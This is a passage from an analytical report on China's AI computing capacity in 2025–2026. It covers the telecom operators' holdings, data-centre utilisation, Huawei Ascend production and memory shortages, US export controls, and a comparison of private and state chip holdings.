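Researchers have trained only scientific models on LineShine, including a model of the forces between atoms that has about a billion weights. V3 has several hundred times as many. Researchers have also used the machine to forecast the atmosphere at a resolution of one kilometre and to screen 10 trillion possible drug compounds. A long language-model run would compete for time with this scientific work, which suits LineShine much better.

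### What the telecom operators have

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom each have much more AI computing power than any known city centre.

| Operator | End of 2025 (exaflops) | June 2026 (exaflops) | Latest figure in H100e, if 16-bit | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China Mobile | 92.5 | 112.7 | 114,000 | Its own chips and rented ones |
| China Telecom | 46 | 70.8 | 72,000 | Its own chips |
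| China Unicom | 45 | – | 45,000 | Total "intelligent computing capacity" |

China Mobile labels its figures as 16-bit in both its *2025 Annual Results* (2026) and its *2026 Interim Results* (2026). The totals in both documents include rented capacity, but neither gives the amount, so China Mobile owns at most 114,000 H100e.

China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports 70.8 exaflops of the company's own computing power and more than 118.8 exaflops of "self-owned and accessed" computing power. The larger figure includes about 48 exaflops that belong to other organisations and are connected to China Telecom's scheduling platform. The 91 exaflops in China Telecom's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) also include other organisations' computing power. The company added 24.8 exaflops of its own in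 the first half of 2026, so it must have owned about 46 of the 91 when the year began.

China Unicom had 45 exaflops of computing capacity according to Caixin's *China Unicom Slashes Spending, Pivots Harder to AI* (2026), and has probably added more since. China Unicom (2026) reported that it invested over 80% more in computing in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. This was about 8.9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion), or 37% of its capital spending.

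At the end of 2025, the three telecom operators together had about 184 exaflops of computing power, less than 12% of the official national total. Even if they owned all of this capacity, others would own most of China's AI computing power.

These totals don't separate Chinese chips from foreign ones, so the domestic share is unknown. China Telecom uses both. Its platform can schedule work on more than 20 types of chip, and it has four clusters of 10,000 chips that it calls "heterogeneous", meaning they contain different kinds. Its earlier Tele-FLM model used Nvidia chips. The share of Chinese chips is probably rising if the reported ban on foreign chips in new state-funded data centres applies to the operators.

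In September 2024 China Telecom announced that it had also trained two language models entirely on Chinese chips, one with 115 billion weights and another with a trillion. The documentation for the smaller model, TeleChat2-115B, lists a Huawei training server with Ascend chips and gives the amount of training data as 10 trillion tokens. Training it on that much data would take about 7 trillion trillion operations, twice as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

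Training TeleChat2 showed that a state operator could complete a large pretraining run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but not how long the run took or how many failures interrupted it. The greater amount of computation used to train TeleChat2 doesn't make it a better model than DeepSeek-V3, which is designed to use far fewer operations per token.

The two models belong to China Telecom's Xingchen family, which the company now describes as "fully homegrown". The company has open-sourced some of the family's models, which China Daily says is rare among state-owned companies.

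### Idle centres in 2024 and 2025

In 2023, officials were already concerned about empty data centres. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other government bodies, called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas using less than half of their racks.

Developers announced more than 500 data centre projects and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, which relays an MIT Technology Review investigation. Chinese publications reported that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. In July 2025 four people told Reuters that utilisation was about 20% to 30%.

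The two estimates agree, but both come from people in the industry rather than a survey, and neither has a clear definition of utilisation. The term can mean the share of racks that hold machines, the share of chips that customers have rented, or the share of time the chips spend calculating. If customers rent every chip in a centre but run them for half the day, its utilisation is 100% by rentals and 50% by time.

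Accounts of the government's target are also inconsistent. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* describes a goal of bringing at least 60% of the country's data centres online, while The Strategist describes a minimum utilisation rate of 60% for each centre.

Still, there is little doubt that many centres were nearly empty. Local governments cancelled over 100 data-centre projects in the 18 months before July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. They would have been very unlikely to do so if customers had been waiting.

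HSBC analyst Helen Fang said in The Star's *Tech war* (2024) that some government-backed centres stood idle because they were far from the largest cities or too small for mainstream customers. Some operators also lacked the skills to run complex AI work, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*.

A national programme begun in 2021 encouraged data centres in western provinces, where electricity is cheap, and local officials competed for investment. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that builders paid little attention to demand and expected the government and state companies to become customers. President Xi Jinping later asked publicly whether every province needed to develop AI and computing power.

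The Strategist also blames network delay, arguing that western centres respond too slowly for inference. Delay matters for financial trading, but much less for a chatbot. The government's target was 20 milliseconds, and a user who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice a delay a few times longer than that. Weak software support, unsuitable chips and a lack of local customers seem more important.

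Centres were already idle in 2024, before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. This timing fits poorly with Sixth Tone's explanation that DeepSeek's efficient models reduced the need for computing power. Cheap, freely available models may have led some companies to stop training their own, but they also gave many more businesses a reason to rent chips for inference.

### What the government did about it

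In early 2025 the state planning agency began a nationwide review. The agency tightened checks on projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. According to a person familiar with the matter, it also wanted new projects to have a contract with a buyer of computing power and to meet a minimum rate of use. Such a contract is a useful test of demand unless the buyer and the project belong to the same local government.

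The industry ministry worked with the three telecom operators on a network through which the country's centres could sell spare capacity. The plan called for standard connections between public centres by 2028. Reuters reported doubts about it, partly because the centres use a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

From 2023, several local governments subsidised customers by issuing vouchers that AI companies could spend on computing. A new centre in Zhengzhou reportedly gave free vouchers to local technology firms. Vouchers increase use of the machines, but they also make the utilisation figures a weaker sign of what customers would pay for themselves.

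In November 2025 China also began to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. These chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and the government wanted companies to use them instead. It would therefore have had a reason to offer the subsidy even if every centre had been full, although The Strategist treats the subsidy as further evidence of weak demand.

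### Whether demand caught up in 2026

Demand rose sharply in 2026. The National Bureau of Statistics put daily use of AI models at more than 140 trillion tokens in March, over 40% more than at the end of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* (2026). TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) reports that the cost of renting an H100 in China rose by 20% to 30% between October 2025 and April 2026.

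Private AI companies began to run short of computing power. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes overloaded services at the start-ups MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic package for AI coding, and ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao model during the Spring Festival to save chip capacity.

The large state sites also filled up, by their own accounts:

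| Site or operator | Reported utilisation in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Shenzhen's Ascend cluster | 92% |
| China Mobile | Over 90% of resources in service |
| China Telecom | 94% |

These rates probably describe capacity that customers or the operators' own departments have reserved, because chips rarely spend over 90% of their time calculating. China Mobile's figure also leaves out any machines not yet in service. Even so, the rates are far above the 20% to 30% reported in 2025, and the operators' revenue supports that contrast. In the first half of 2026, revenue from AI computing grew by 95% at China Telecom and by 130% at China Mobile.

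The glut persists in some places. In November 2026 Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told an industry conference that there was both a surplus and a shortage of computing power. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports mismatches between chip models, regions and times of day. For example, a start-up whose software needs 2,000 linked Nvidia chips gains little from 200 idle Ascend chips in a western province.

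Inference could make more of these small centres useful. Liu Wenqiang of the China Center for Information Industry Development expects inference to make up 85% of China's AI computing by 2030, according to Xinhua. But by then, old chips may be too slow to earn back the cost of their electricity.

### How much private AI companies rent

No published data show how much state-owned capacity private AI companies rent. Shenzhen's customers include universities and research institutes as well as companies, and the telecom operators report revenue by service rather than by type of customer. Revenue does put an upper limit on how much private AI companies could be renting.

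China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan ($800 million) from AI computing services in the first half of 2026. At $2 an hour each, that would rent about 92,000 H100s for six months. China Mobile had the equivalent of roughly 104,000 H100s on average during that time, so outside customers may have been paying for most of its capacity. The share would be smaller if it charged more than $2 or if the revenue included other services.

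Those customers include government bodies and ordinary businesses as well as AI developers. Even if private AI companies had paid the entire $800 million, that would be only slightly more than the average six-month cost of Tencent's lease with Oracle. State operators are therefore unlikely to be the main source of computing power for the largest private developers, though they could be very important to a start-up.

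Private companies probably depend more on the operators' buildings than on their computing services. China Mobile earned 19 billion yuan from data centres in the same half-year, more than three times what it earned from AI computing services. China Telecom earned 34.5 billion yuan from data centres in 2025 and 12.3 billion from AI and AI computing services. Chips that private companies install in this rented space remain privately owned.

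Telecom operators also use computing power that belongs to others. China Mobile rents chips, and outside organisations have connected 48 exaflops to China Telecom's platform, which could include private companies' machines.

The November 2026 rule on remote access may lead more private developers to use the state operators, but these have little spare capacity. If China Mobile really uses over 90% of its capacity and China Telecom 94%, they have at most about 16,000 H100e to spare between them, while Tencent's lease with Oracle is for at least six times that amount.

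## Domestic chips: how many are made, how well they work and who receives them

Huawei had made about 1.25 million AI chips by early 2026 and may make another 1.5 million over the whole year. Most domestic chips, meaning AI chips designed by Chinese companies, can't be traced to an owner. Those that can are divided about evenly between private and state owners, although state clusters rely heavily on domestic chips.

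### How many chips Huawei makes

The figure of 1.25 million is ChinaTalk's count of 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, together worth about 701,000 H100e.

Estimates for single years differ widely:

| Year | Press reports | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 200,000 (910Bs only) | 507,000 | – |
| 2025 | 400,000 (target) | 805,000 | 800,000 |
| 2026 | – | 250,000 to 300,000 without foreign memory, as forecast in 2025 | 1.5 million |

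Blablová and Rahman cite the press figures. For SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues rejected a reported output of 200,000 Ascends as much too low.

Sales data for 2026 support the higher estimates. IDC counted 133,000 T-Head chips in the first half of the year, or 7% of the Chinese market, so Huawei's 28% share implies about 530,000 chips. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship almost twice as many in the second half.

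Huawei's revenue fits the production estimates less well. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, gives AI chip revenue of $7.5 billion in 2025 and an expected $12 billion in 2026. The 2025 revenue comes to about $9,300 per chip if Huawei sold 805,000 chips. But Blablová and Rahman put the price of the older 910B at around $16,000. At that price, $7.5 billion would buy only about 470,000 chips. Huawei may give large discounts or keep many chips for its own cloud business. The production estimates could also be too high.

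Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the supply of memory, which differs for each type of chip:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | H100e per chip | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Source of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 3.2 | Mostly a stockpile from Samsung |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
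| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The total is about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. If Huawei reaches that total, it will have produced about 1.6 million H100e since early 2024.

Huawei's Ascend 950 has a lower rated speed than the 910C it replaces because of how and where Huawei now has to make its chips.

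### Chip dies and the factories that make them

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Another plant then mounts one or more working dies beside memory in a single package. An Ascend 910B has one main die and a 910C has two.

American rules have barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, but according to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC.

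Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was enough to make every chip in ChinaTalk's count. The 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs contain 1.9 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 2.4 million if packaging ruined a fifth of them. Some of the dies came from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, so the TSMC stock lasted longer. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected it to run out within nine months.

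SMIC uses older equipment because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Its yield, the share of dies that work, is reportedly below 50% for 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yields are lowest for large dies, which are more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin a die.

This helps explain why the Ascend 950 is slower. Huawei reduced each of the two main dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950. In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70% of small phone chips working would leave about 18% of the 910C's dies working, compared with 35% of the 950's. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would supply about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s, before packaging losses.

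On those assumptions, a million Ascend 950s would take about 40,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, so Huawei could get its dies from less than a tenth of a year's production. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips need the rest.

Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that SMIC, Hua Hong and several chipmakers linked to Huawei are adding advanced production lines or trying to start them.

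### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor. Thousands of short connections let it move data much faster than ordinary memory. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, lead the market, and American rules now bar them from selling their latest products to Chinese AI chipmakers.

The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, which gave Chinese buyers time to prepare. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month. Including earlier deliveries and other suppliers, China accumulated about 13 million.

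To calculate how long this stock could last, Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of it, or 10.4 million stacks. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight. Allowing for packaging losses, Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei probably used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025, which raises the number of 910Cs it could make in 2026 to 430,000. Epoch AI expects none of the stockpile to be left after that.

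China's own HBM comes mainly from the memory maker CXMT, which is only beginning large-scale production. In 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They concluded that Huawei's output would fall unless it smuggled in more HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is similar, partly because it uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT.

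Huawei avoided the expected fall mainly by designing a chip without HBM, the 950PR. This chip handles only the first stage of inference, processing the user's input. The model can process many tokens of a long document together, loading its weights once for all of them, so fast arithmetic matters more than fast memory. Slower memory can therefore work for this stage, although Patel and colleagues had dismissed it as unsuitable for large-scale inference. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answers.

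The 950PR is a poor replacement for Nvidia's H20 because its memory is only 40% as fast, so models running on it would generate answers more slowly. Its rated computing speed is 3.4 times the H20's in 8-bit. Tom's Hardware relays a lower estimate of 2.8 times, based on a 4-bit number format the H20 doesn't support.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year by 2028 if it had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM. More smuggled memory or more chips like the 950PR would raise that number.

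### The rule on foreign factories

In November 2026 the United States also made it harder for other Chinese designers to use foreign factories. Until then, TSMC could make a Chinese company's chip without a licence if it examined the design and found the computing power low enough. American rules now presume such chips are restricted when the design comes from an affected Chinese customer, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

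TSMC has halted affected orders for chips made on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence. Chinese designers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but only without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC is also checking customers' parent companies, main shareholders and shipping routes, which should make it harder to repeat what Huawei did through Sophgo. The Financial Times reported that Samsung had also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

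A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November. MERICS was therefore slightly wrong to describe all Chinese AI chip companies as dependent on SMIC, though they all may be soon. Huawei already had to avoid or deceive TSMC, so the rule hurts its Chinese competitors more, and they will now want SMIC's capacity too.

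### A forecast that expected Nvidia's H200 to dominate

Before the H200 imports stalled, AI governance researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% range from 150,000 to 600,000. He left out rented chips. At 2.5 H100e per B300, his central forecast is 800,000 H100e:

| Source | Share of forecast | Forecast (H100e) | Evidence by late 2026 (H100e) |
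| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legally imported H200s | About 60% | 480,000 | About 20,000 reported by August |
| Ascends made in China | About 25% | 200,000 | 880,000 for the year, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad illegally | The rest | 120,000 | No estimate for 2026 |

Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A month later, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. This adds 10,000 H100e to what each company owns, but is only 4% of the H200s in Grunewald's forecast.

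Much larger shipments to the mainland look unlikely under the reported terms. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences allow each company up to 100,000 H200s, more than the 75,000 reported earlier. But most of these chips must stay outside the mainland.

EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gives an estimate of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November. If that were true and China let them in, Grunewald's forecast for H200s would come true very late. The number is doubtful because it would use up the full licences of at least six companies. The article also describes a university buying two H200s in October for 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. That is more than twice the $27,000 per chip reported for ByteDance's planned order, which suggests that very few H200s were getting into China.

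Grunewald underestimated Ascend production for much the same reason as SemiAnalysis. He expected the HBM shortage to limit it, but almost 380,000 of the 880,000 H100e in Epoch AI's figure come from the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. His total may still have been about right. China's official computing capacity grew by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, which is within his range for the year, though the official figure may include older chips that the ministry had not counted before.

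TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, also changed its forecast. In December 2025 it projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. By August, its *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put the share at nearly 90%. IDC's data imply that Nvidia still had over a third of the market in the first half of 2026, but IDC counts the number of chips and probably includes less powerful ones.

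### What a chip delivers in practice

The best-known check on Huawei's ratings is DeepSeek's test, which put the Ascend 910C at about 60% of an H100's performance, while the specifications suggest 76%. If the lower figure is right, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count are equivalent to about 390,000 H100s instead of 499,000.

The estimate of the 910C's speed depends on what DeepSeek compared. Blablová and Rahman took 60% of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, which gives about 593 trillion operations per second, or nearly 80% of the 910C's own rating. But the H100 reached only 70% to 75% of its rating in SemiAnalysis's tests. Their estimate would therefore mean that Huawei's chip gets closer to its rated speed than Nvidia's does, which is hard to believe. DeepSeek more likely compared the speeds of both chips on real work, in which case the 910C managed about 420 to 450 trillion operations per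 second, or less than 60% of its rating.

A test of one chip also leaves out the time it spends waiting for others. Ascend 910Cs in ordinary servers can exchange data over a standard connection at 64 gigabytes per second. Huawei's larger systems have much faster links:

| System | Chips on the fast network | Speed per chip, one way (gigabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 900 |
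| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 384 | 400 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD (950) | 8,192 | 1,000, on a shared network |

Within a rack of 72 chips, Nvidia's links are more than twice as fast as those in Huawei's CloudMatrix, but traffic leaving the Nvidia rack slows to about 100 gigabytes per second. A job that needs 384 chips to exchange data constantly may therefore lose less speed on Huawei's system than the difference in link speeds suggests.

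The SuperPoD figure is harder to interpret. It gives the speed at which each chip can send data into the network, but messages to distant chips pass through several shared links, where congestion can delay them. Epoch AI says Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the whole system works.

Connecting so many chips has drawbacks. Tom's Hardware reports that a CloudMatrix 384 uses nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems. It also needs many optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back, and each of these can fail. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) describes a planned 4,096-chip design in which 5,500 new units replace 40,000 optical modules, or about ten per chip. Huawei expects the new system to be available 99.8% of the time, leaving it out of service for about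 17 hours a year.

### Huawei's software

Huawei's CANN software turns the operations in an AI model into instructions for Huawei's chips. It also affects how well a system divides work and moves data. Nvidia's CUDA does the same job and had a 12-year head start.

Better software can increase speed more than a better chip can. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia machine produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Both programs were written for Nvidia hardware, so the test doesn't measure CANN's performance.

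DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips is the clearest failure. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei has also sent teams to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to adapt their training programs to the chips.

Reports from 2026 are more favorable, notably those on the post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and on Shenzhen's city cluster. Huawei also changed the Ascend 950's circuits to support CUDA's style of programming, so developers should find it easier to move their programs to the chip.

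DeepSeek's release of DeepInfer in December may help other companies more directly. Chu reports that, until now, running models on Ascend chips has usually required adapting software designed for Nvidia.

Most private laboratories still prefer Nvidia for training. Blablová and Rahman found that developers trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as beginning to power training as well as inference. But in September 2026, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, said that leading laboratories such as DeepSeek still relied largely on Nvidia for training. ChinaTalk considers the real performance of Huawei's hardware an open question until independent testers can include it in their comparisons.

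### Who owns the domestic chips

Beijing has reportedly ordered new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips, so most of the state's new chips are probably domestic. Private companies can buy domestic chips too, so the state doesn't necessarily receive most of them.

The estimates for individual holders allow a rough test:

| Holder | Domestic chips (H100e) | What the figure includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
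| **Private** | | |
| ByteDance | 18,000 to 188,000 | Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar |
| Alibaba | 42,000 to 84,000 | T-Head only |
| Tencent | 0 to 15,000 | Enflame only |
| **Private total** | **60,000 to 287,000** | |
| **State** | | |
| Three telecom operators | 0 to 231,000 | None to all of their reported computing power |
| Sugon's cluster and the national supercomputing network | 17,000 to 43,000 | 100,000 to 250,000 chips at 0.17 H100e each |
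| Shenzhen's city cluster | 14,000 | Both phases |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | 11,000 | Cloud Brain II and the running part of Cloud Brain III |
| **State total** | **42,000 to 299,000** | |

The two ranges are almost the same. The private range leaves out Tencent's Huawei chips, though Huawei is Tencent's largest Chinese supplier, and the state range leaves out dozens of smaller city centres. The top of the private range depends on Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the Inner Mongolia campus. The top of the state range is based on the assumption that the telecom operators have no Nvidia chips, but China Telecom has some.

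Most domestic chips are missing from the table. ChinaTalk's figure of 904,000 H100e and Huawei's estimated production for 2026 add up to about 1.8 million H100e. Even the two highest totals in the table together account for only a third of that.

Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes were in use. If each has 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 chips in total. Shenzhen's cluster and the running part of Cloud Brain III together have an estimated 31,000 chips, enough for about 80 supernodes. That leaves more than 900 supernodes unaccounted for at other sites, whose owners could be companies, telecom operators, city governments or Huawei.

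Huawei keeps some of its chips. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei's cloud business would start renting out Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad two months later. Chips in Huawei's cloud count as private holdings because Huawei says its employees own the company. However, the government treats Huawei as a national champion, and some of its cloud customers are probably state bodies.

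Spending is another clue to who buys Huawei's chips. Reuters found $3.4 billion of state investment in computing centres in 2024, which had to cover buildings as well as chips. Huawei earned more than twice that amount from AI chips in 2025. Unless public investment rose sharply that year, when the central government was tightening checks on new centres, other buyers must have supplied more than half of Huawei's revenue from these chips. Those buyers include the state telecom operators, which pay from their own budgets, so the private share could still be below half.

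The newest orders point more clearly to private companies as buyers. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, though deliveries may take much longer. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are also shifting spending from Nvidia to domestic suppliers.

In 2026, domestic chips appear to go to both state and private buyers, with private companies placing the largest known orders. The state may have held most of these chips in 2023, when city computing centres were among Huawei's most visible customers.

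### How far the government decides who gets them

The best evidence of government allocation is about factory capacity. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal's *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC distributed its output and were trying to give Huawei priority.

Even if Huawei's main problem was memory, officials had reason to step in at SMIC. Huawei still had stockpiled HBM at the time, but its stock of TSMC dies was running down, so it needed SMIC's dies to use the memory. Other chip designers and makers of phone processors wanted the same production lines.

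Giving Huawei priority mainly hurts customers of other chip designers. ByteDance buys from Cambricon as well as Huawei, and Alibaba needs manufacturing capacity for T-Head, so both could lose supply even if no official decides how many finished chips they may have. Huawei's priority does not in itself favour state users, since Huawei also sells to ByteDance and Tencent.

Beijing has more direct control over demand. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) links the shortage to the reported order on state-backed data centres. The order guaranteed customers for Huawei and its Chinese rivals but did not increase supply. Private companies then had to compete with those centres for the same chips.

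There is no comparable public evidence that officials assign finished Ascends to particular users. Huawei's pricing suggests that buyers' budgets affect who gets them. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to the Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, and told customers that components were scarce. If officials had assigned every chip in advance, Huawei would have had less need to ration them by price. Higher prices favour buyers with large budgets, such as ByteDance, over a city computing centre. But Huawei could raise its prices and still serve politically important customers first, and its contracts are not public.

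## Whether export controls favoured private or state holders

ByteDance and Tencent can use far more AI computing power than any known state holder in China, much of it on rented Nvidia machines abroad. They might be even further ahead without American export controls, so their lead doesn't show that the controls helped them. Saying that the controls favoured a holder could mean that it ended up with more computing power than others, or that it did better than it would have done without them.

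### The holders side by side

The table uses the latest estimate for each holder, so the dates differ by up to two years.

| Holder | Main chips | H100e | Owned or rented | Main supplier | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Private** | | | | | |
| ByteDance, in China | H20s, older Nvidia chips, Ascends | 114,000 to 345,000 | Owned | Nvidia, possibly Huawei | Low |
| ByteDance, abroad | Advanced Nvidia chips | 312,000 to 824,000 | Rented | Nvidia | Low |
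| Tencent, in China | H20s and older Nvidia chips | 73,000 to 138,000, plus Ascends | Owned | Nvidia | Medium |
| Tencent, abroad | Advanced Nvidia chips | 165,000 to 365,000 | Rented, partly not yet in use | Nvidia | Medium |
| Alibaba | T-Head's Zhenwu chips | 42,000 to 84,000, plus Nvidia chips | Owned | T-Head and Nvidia | Low |
| DeepSeek, early 2025 | A100s, H800s, H100s, H20s | 5,000 to 28,000 | Mostly owned | Nvidia | Low |
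| Huawei, Horinger site | Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs | About 81,000 | Owned | Huawei | Medium |
| **State** | | | | | |
| China Mobile | Not published | Up to 114,000 | Owned and rented | Not published | Medium |
| China Telecom | Chinese and foreign | 72,000 | Owned | Not published | Medium |
| China Unicom | Not published | 45,000 | Not published | Not published | Medium |
| Sugon's Zhengzhou cluster | Chinese AI chips | 17,000 to 34,000 | Owned | Hygon | Medium |
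| Shenzhen's city cluster | Ascend 910Cs | 14,000 | Owned | Huawei | High |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Ascends | 11,000 | Owned | Huawei | Medium |

The ByteDance and Tencent rows include the 10,000 H200s that each company reportedly received by August 2026. The Huawei row comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which estimates the computing power of a campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images and lists Huawei as the chips' owner. If those chips were all 910Cs, they would fill about 270 of the roughly 900 Huawei supernodes with no known owner.

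DeepSeek may also have more computing power than the table shows. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng reportedly said DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips (Cunningham, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, 2026). These would equal about 8,000 H100e if they are Ascend 950s, or about 12,000 if they are 910Cs. The table leaves them out because "allocated" could mean bought, rented or reserved.

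Some of the differences are larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. Even on the low estimates, ByteDance and Tencent together rent 477,000 H100e abroad, compared with 290,000 for all the state holders in the table on the high estimates. ByteDance owns or rents at least 426,000 H100e in total, nearly four times the most that China Mobile could have.

It is much less certain that private companies own more chips than the state. In the table, private companies own between 315,000 and 676,000 H100e, which is above the state's range, but only if Huawei counts as private. All the owned chips in the table make up at most 37% of the official national total for September 2026. The table omits dozens of city centres, Alibaba's Nvidia chips and Tencent's Ascends. If state bodies own most of the rest of the national total, at least 1.6 million H100e, they own more than private companies do.

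### The case that private companies gained

Each American rule still allowed some chips to be sold to China, and private companies had the money to buy them quickly. They bought H800s, then H20s, and rented newer chips abroad, while the supercomputing centres on the US Entity List needed a licence even for the weaker chips. By the end of 2025, Chinese customers were renting more than twice as much computing power abroad as China had ever imported legally, and the known large customers were private.

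Omdia (2025) gives another reason to think private companies kept the benefit. It reports that the large Chinese cloud companies had stockpiled H800s and H20s, but customers could seldom find these chips in their cloud services. Omdia infers that the companies were using the chips mainly to develop their own models. A university or start-up without its own stock could not easily rent these chips.

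ChinaTalk argues that remote access makes the controls on the most advanced chips effectively powerless. It comes closest to the view that Chinese companies are better off because of the controls, but it doesn't claim this.

The export controls left ByteDance ahead of the listed supercomputing centres, but it would be hard to argue that they benefited the company, because it got a third of the rated computing power it could otherwise have had for the price. Its 230,000 H20s from 2024 equal 34,000 H100e and would have cost about $2.8 billion at $12,000 each. The same money would have bought about 102,000 H100e in H200s at $27,000 per chip, the price reported for ByteDance's planned order.

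### The case that state clusters gained

Controls can also favour whoever is most willing to use Chinese chips. Huawei needed large customers while its software was still poor. It found them in city computing centres and in state-funded data centres, which Beijing reportedly ordered to use Chinese chips. These centres have a supplier that Washington can't bar from selling to them.

Private companies' Nvidia chips in China are getting old, and few new ones are arriving. Legal imports of foreign chips equalled about 29% of China's official computing capacity at the end of 2025. By September 2026 the figure had fallen to about 18%, even with the 20,000 H200s reported by August. Smuggled chips are newer, but ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia wouldn't service a cluster built from them.

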